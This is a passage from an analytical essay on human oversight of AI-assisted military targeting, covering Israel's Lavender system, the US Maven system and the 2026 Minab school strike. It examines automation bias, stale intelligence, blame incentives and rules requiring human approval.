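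Longer reviews might also have been worth the effort. Suppose one name in ten is wrong, and analysts catch half of these errors in a ten-minute review but none in a 20-second review. The longer reviews would take 1,850 wrongly listed people off the list and require about 5,960 extra hours, or just over three hours for each of them. Analysts would probably also take some militants off the list, so the value of the longer reviews would depend on how well they told the two groups apart.

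These totals depend on inputs that the military disputes. Analysts may not have reviewed every name, and some names would have needed several reviews as the intelligence changed.

### Deference or accepted risk

Analysts may have kept their reviews short because they deferred to the machine, or because commanders had decided to accept a low level of confidence and the analysts were mostly following orders. The reported change from two sources to one supports the second explanation, because the policy applied however much an analyst trusted Lavender. One of the Post's sources said that halving the work was "okay, because it's war", but that soldiers "sometimes cut all the work". In the *Black Box Warfare* experiments, Israeli personnel were also less willing to approve strikes based on AI than on human intelligence.

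But commanders can over-rely on software too. If they knowingly accepted more mistakes when they lowered the standard of proof, they made a choice about risk. If they lowered it because they wrongly assumed that Lavender was nearly always right, they showed automation bias, and the new rule spread that bias to everyone below them. The public accounts don't show which happened.

Some commanders couldn't have corrected for the software's weaknesses. An analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, but a former senior official said reports to senior commanders didn't distinguish algorithmic findings from human ones. A commander who knew that one of the language systems misunderstood Arabic slang would still not have known which targets to doubt.

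Commanders also set limits on civilian harm that an analyst could not change. A former legal adviser to the Israeli military told the Post that the acceptable ratio in 2014 was one civilian for a high-level militant. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli human rights group, said the ratio in the Gaza war was about 15 civilians for a low-level militant. The military says its assessments follow the law of armed conflict. An analyst who correctly confirms that a man is a low-level militant has no error to override, even if the analyst thinks 15 deaths are far too many.

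A soldier told the Post about an order to estimate how many people were still in about 50 buildings. The method divided the number of mobile phones connecting to a nearby tower by the number of people thought to live in the district. If the result was 25% or less, a green light appeared and the building could go to a commander for a decision.

Suppose 1,000 people normally live in the district and the tower counts 240 phones. The result is 24%, so the light is green. If only 60% of the people present have a working phone, 400 people are there and the true figure is 40%. The soldier saw this flaw and thought phoning residents would be more accurate, but phoning takes longer. Noticing the error isn't enough to correct it if the unit has orders to use the phone count.

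Shereshevsky argues that software that finds many more lawful targets weakens armies' restraint, even if reviews are perfect. The law permits attacks on legitimate targets but doesn't require them, and armies have often held back partly because they couldn't find or strike every target. He and Yuval Shany suggest setting stricter limits on civilian harm when software assisted the strike, or allowing such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that his argument is theoretical, and that a determined army might cause similar destruction without the software.

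### Maven and the school in Minab

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, with help from the Maven Smart System. Two Tomahawk missiles hit one of these targets, the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, on 28 February 2026. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, while Iranian state media reported 182. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

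As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not released its findings. Reports based on officials' accounts give three possible causes, which call for different remedies.

The intelligence was out of date. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation that drew on officials involved in the Pentagon's review. US databases still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, although walls had separated the school from the neighbouring base by about 2017. An analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, and the people who planned the strike never saw the notes. Even a very sceptical Maven user could have missed the error if they checked only the official record.

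Senior commanders also bypassed alerts that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date, according to CNN's sources in Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform. If these reports are right, the software gave correct warnings and people overrode them, which is the opposite of automation bias.

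The third reported cause is over-reliance on Maven. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at US Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or contradictory records, and that it wasn't clear why they expected this. The system took in the outdated record and listed the site as a recommended target for the first day. It is also unclear whether Maven carried the alerts in CNN's account. If it did, the staff's expectation was reasonable, and the failure may have been that the people who saw the alerts weren't the ones checking the targets.

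Palantir, which makes Maven, denies that its software was at fault. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". That could be literally true, because software can work as designed and still pass on a false record. But an old record can look recently verified when it appears on a list of recommended targets, particularly to someone who thinks the software has checked it for contradictions.

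After the strike, Palantir added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. The feature might have helped staff who thought Maven was already doing this, but it would do little about commanders who bypass warnings. To stop them, the Pentagon would need a rule that blocks a target until someone has rechecked it.

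Planners could have prepared many targets beforehand, so the rate of strikes on the first day doesn't show how long each review took. Torpey reports, however, that work on target lists had gone from taking hours to taking minutes, and that the pace left less time for extra confirmation. The Pentagon had also cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90%, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the Minab site before the launch. One person spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets would need about 167 hours, so the cuts had made it impossible in practice for a specialist to check every target.

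Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". Cohen reports that, as of early July, the Pentagon hadn't ordered the detailed intelligence review that usually follows a notable strike. Central Command also restricted access to interviews that might have helped commanders still attacking Iran. A US official said the independent investigation was meant to replace the usual review, but few of the people choosing new targets could learn from it while it remained secret.

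The 2026 commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* points out that no rule requires a pause, independent audit and public accounting after grave civilian harm. A mandatory pause would at least make commanders look for a shared fault before approving more targets from the same database. It would also delay strikes on genuine targets, so its value would depend on how quickly investigators worked.

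### How blame changes the decision

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the nearest human takes the blame for a failure of a system they barely controlled. Blaming the operator protects the system and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

The officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to ready in 2003 fits this description fairly well. He made a mistake, but his order caused a launch only because of the battery's mode and a false label. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the missiles within seconds. Blaming whoever gave the final approval for the Minab strike could be similarly misleading. A US official told CNN that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

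The expectation of blame can affect whether an operator overrides a system. Let q be the operator's estimate of the probability that the system is wrong. Let B_R be the blame for rejecting a correct output, and B_A the blame for accepting a wrong one. An operator who cared only about avoiding blame would override when:

**q > B_R / (B_R + B_A)**

If rejecting a correct output brings three times as much blame as accepting a wrong one, the operator will override only when at least 75% sure that the system is wrong. Blame could easily be this uneven in a headquarters that notices every delay but seldom learns which strikes were mistaken. If accepting a wrong output brings nine times as much blame as rejecting a correct one, the threshold falls to 10%, and the operator will reject many outputs that are probably right.

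Few real operators would do this calculation, and they also care about the mission and the people they might kill. But the formula shows why harsher punishment for mistaken strikes wouldn't necessarily improve judgement. Crews could reject more labels, both wrong and correct, without getting better at telling them apart.

People may also hesitate to object if objecting seems to harm careers. The Washington Post's sources said that Israel's signals intelligence unit removed several leaders whom it considered resistant to AI. Junior analysts there could once take warnings straight to senior commanders, but two former military leaders said that this culture had eroded. In the United States, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency lost his job after his agency's assessment contradicted the president's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites and, Cohen reports, outraged the White House.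 These events give analysts a reason to stay silent, but they don't show that anyone did so about a particular target.

Lushenko found that senior US officers sometimes support AI they distrust, so crews can't safely assume that a commander who supports a system also trusts it. A commander who wants crews to question a system needs to tell them so, and then protect those who delay a strike for a sensible reason, even if the target turns out to be genuine.

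### Speed, delegation and mandatory human decisions

The case for letting a system fire without human approval is strongest in missile defence, because in a saturation attack missiles arrive faster than a person can approve each shot. Commanders can still decide beforehand where automatic fire is allowed, which objects the system may target and when the permission ends.

Supporters of faster targeting also argue that it saves lives overall. Blaise Misztal, of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, told The Washington Post that finding and removing enemy capabilities sooner shortens wars and reduces casualties. That could be true when a delay would let a rocket crew fire again, but the war with Iran gives the broader claim little support. US forces struck 13,000 targets in the first month, yet Iran was still attacking American forces nearly nine months after the war began.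 Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". A slower campaign might not have worked better, but the number of targets struck is a weak measure of success.

The need for speed also varies by target. A mobile launcher may be gone in ten minutes, so a ten-minute review could mean not striking it at all. The school in Minab had been in the same place for years, had a website and appeared on Google Maps. Planners could have checked it before the war, and taking it off the list for another day of review would probably have had little downside. It makes sense to require a longer human review for fixed sites while allowing automatic fire at incoming missiles.

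Advocates of mandatory human decisions want someone to weigh facts that aren't in the database and to judge whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. Requiring a person to decide also makes it easier to hold someone responsible. Human slowness also limits how quickly armies can produce targets. Yossi Sariel, who led Israel's signals intelligence unit, wrote before the war that AI could "blast open" this "human bottleneck". But according to Shereshevsky, this limit has helped keep armies from using all the force the law permits.

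US policy doesn't settle the dispute. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every attack. Requiring that approval would prevent some automatic errors, but it would also cause deaths when a correct system had to wait for someone who couldn't decide in time.

### Whether approval guarantees judgement

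Requiring a person's approval doesn't ensure they will exercise any judgement. Israeli policy requires an officer to sign off on each recommendation, yet the Post's sources described checks that established only that the target was male. David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes a person made the final decision to strike Minab, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). He may well be right, but that doesn't show whether the person saw the warnings, knew the age of the intelligence or had time to question it.

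Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that software whose formal role is only to advise can still constrain or exclude meaningful human involvement. An officer who approves targets needs evidence from outside the record behind the recommendation, enough time to examine it, and the authority to refuse in order to exercise real judgement. An officer with all three may still approve nearly every target because the list is good, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that the officer approved targets without judgement.

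A military could test its officers the way it might test an air defence crew, by secretly mixing known false targets with real ones and making sure that no one can attack the false ones. The test should match the pace and staffing of a real campaign, because officers who catch most errors when they have ten minutes might catch almost none when they have 20 seconds.
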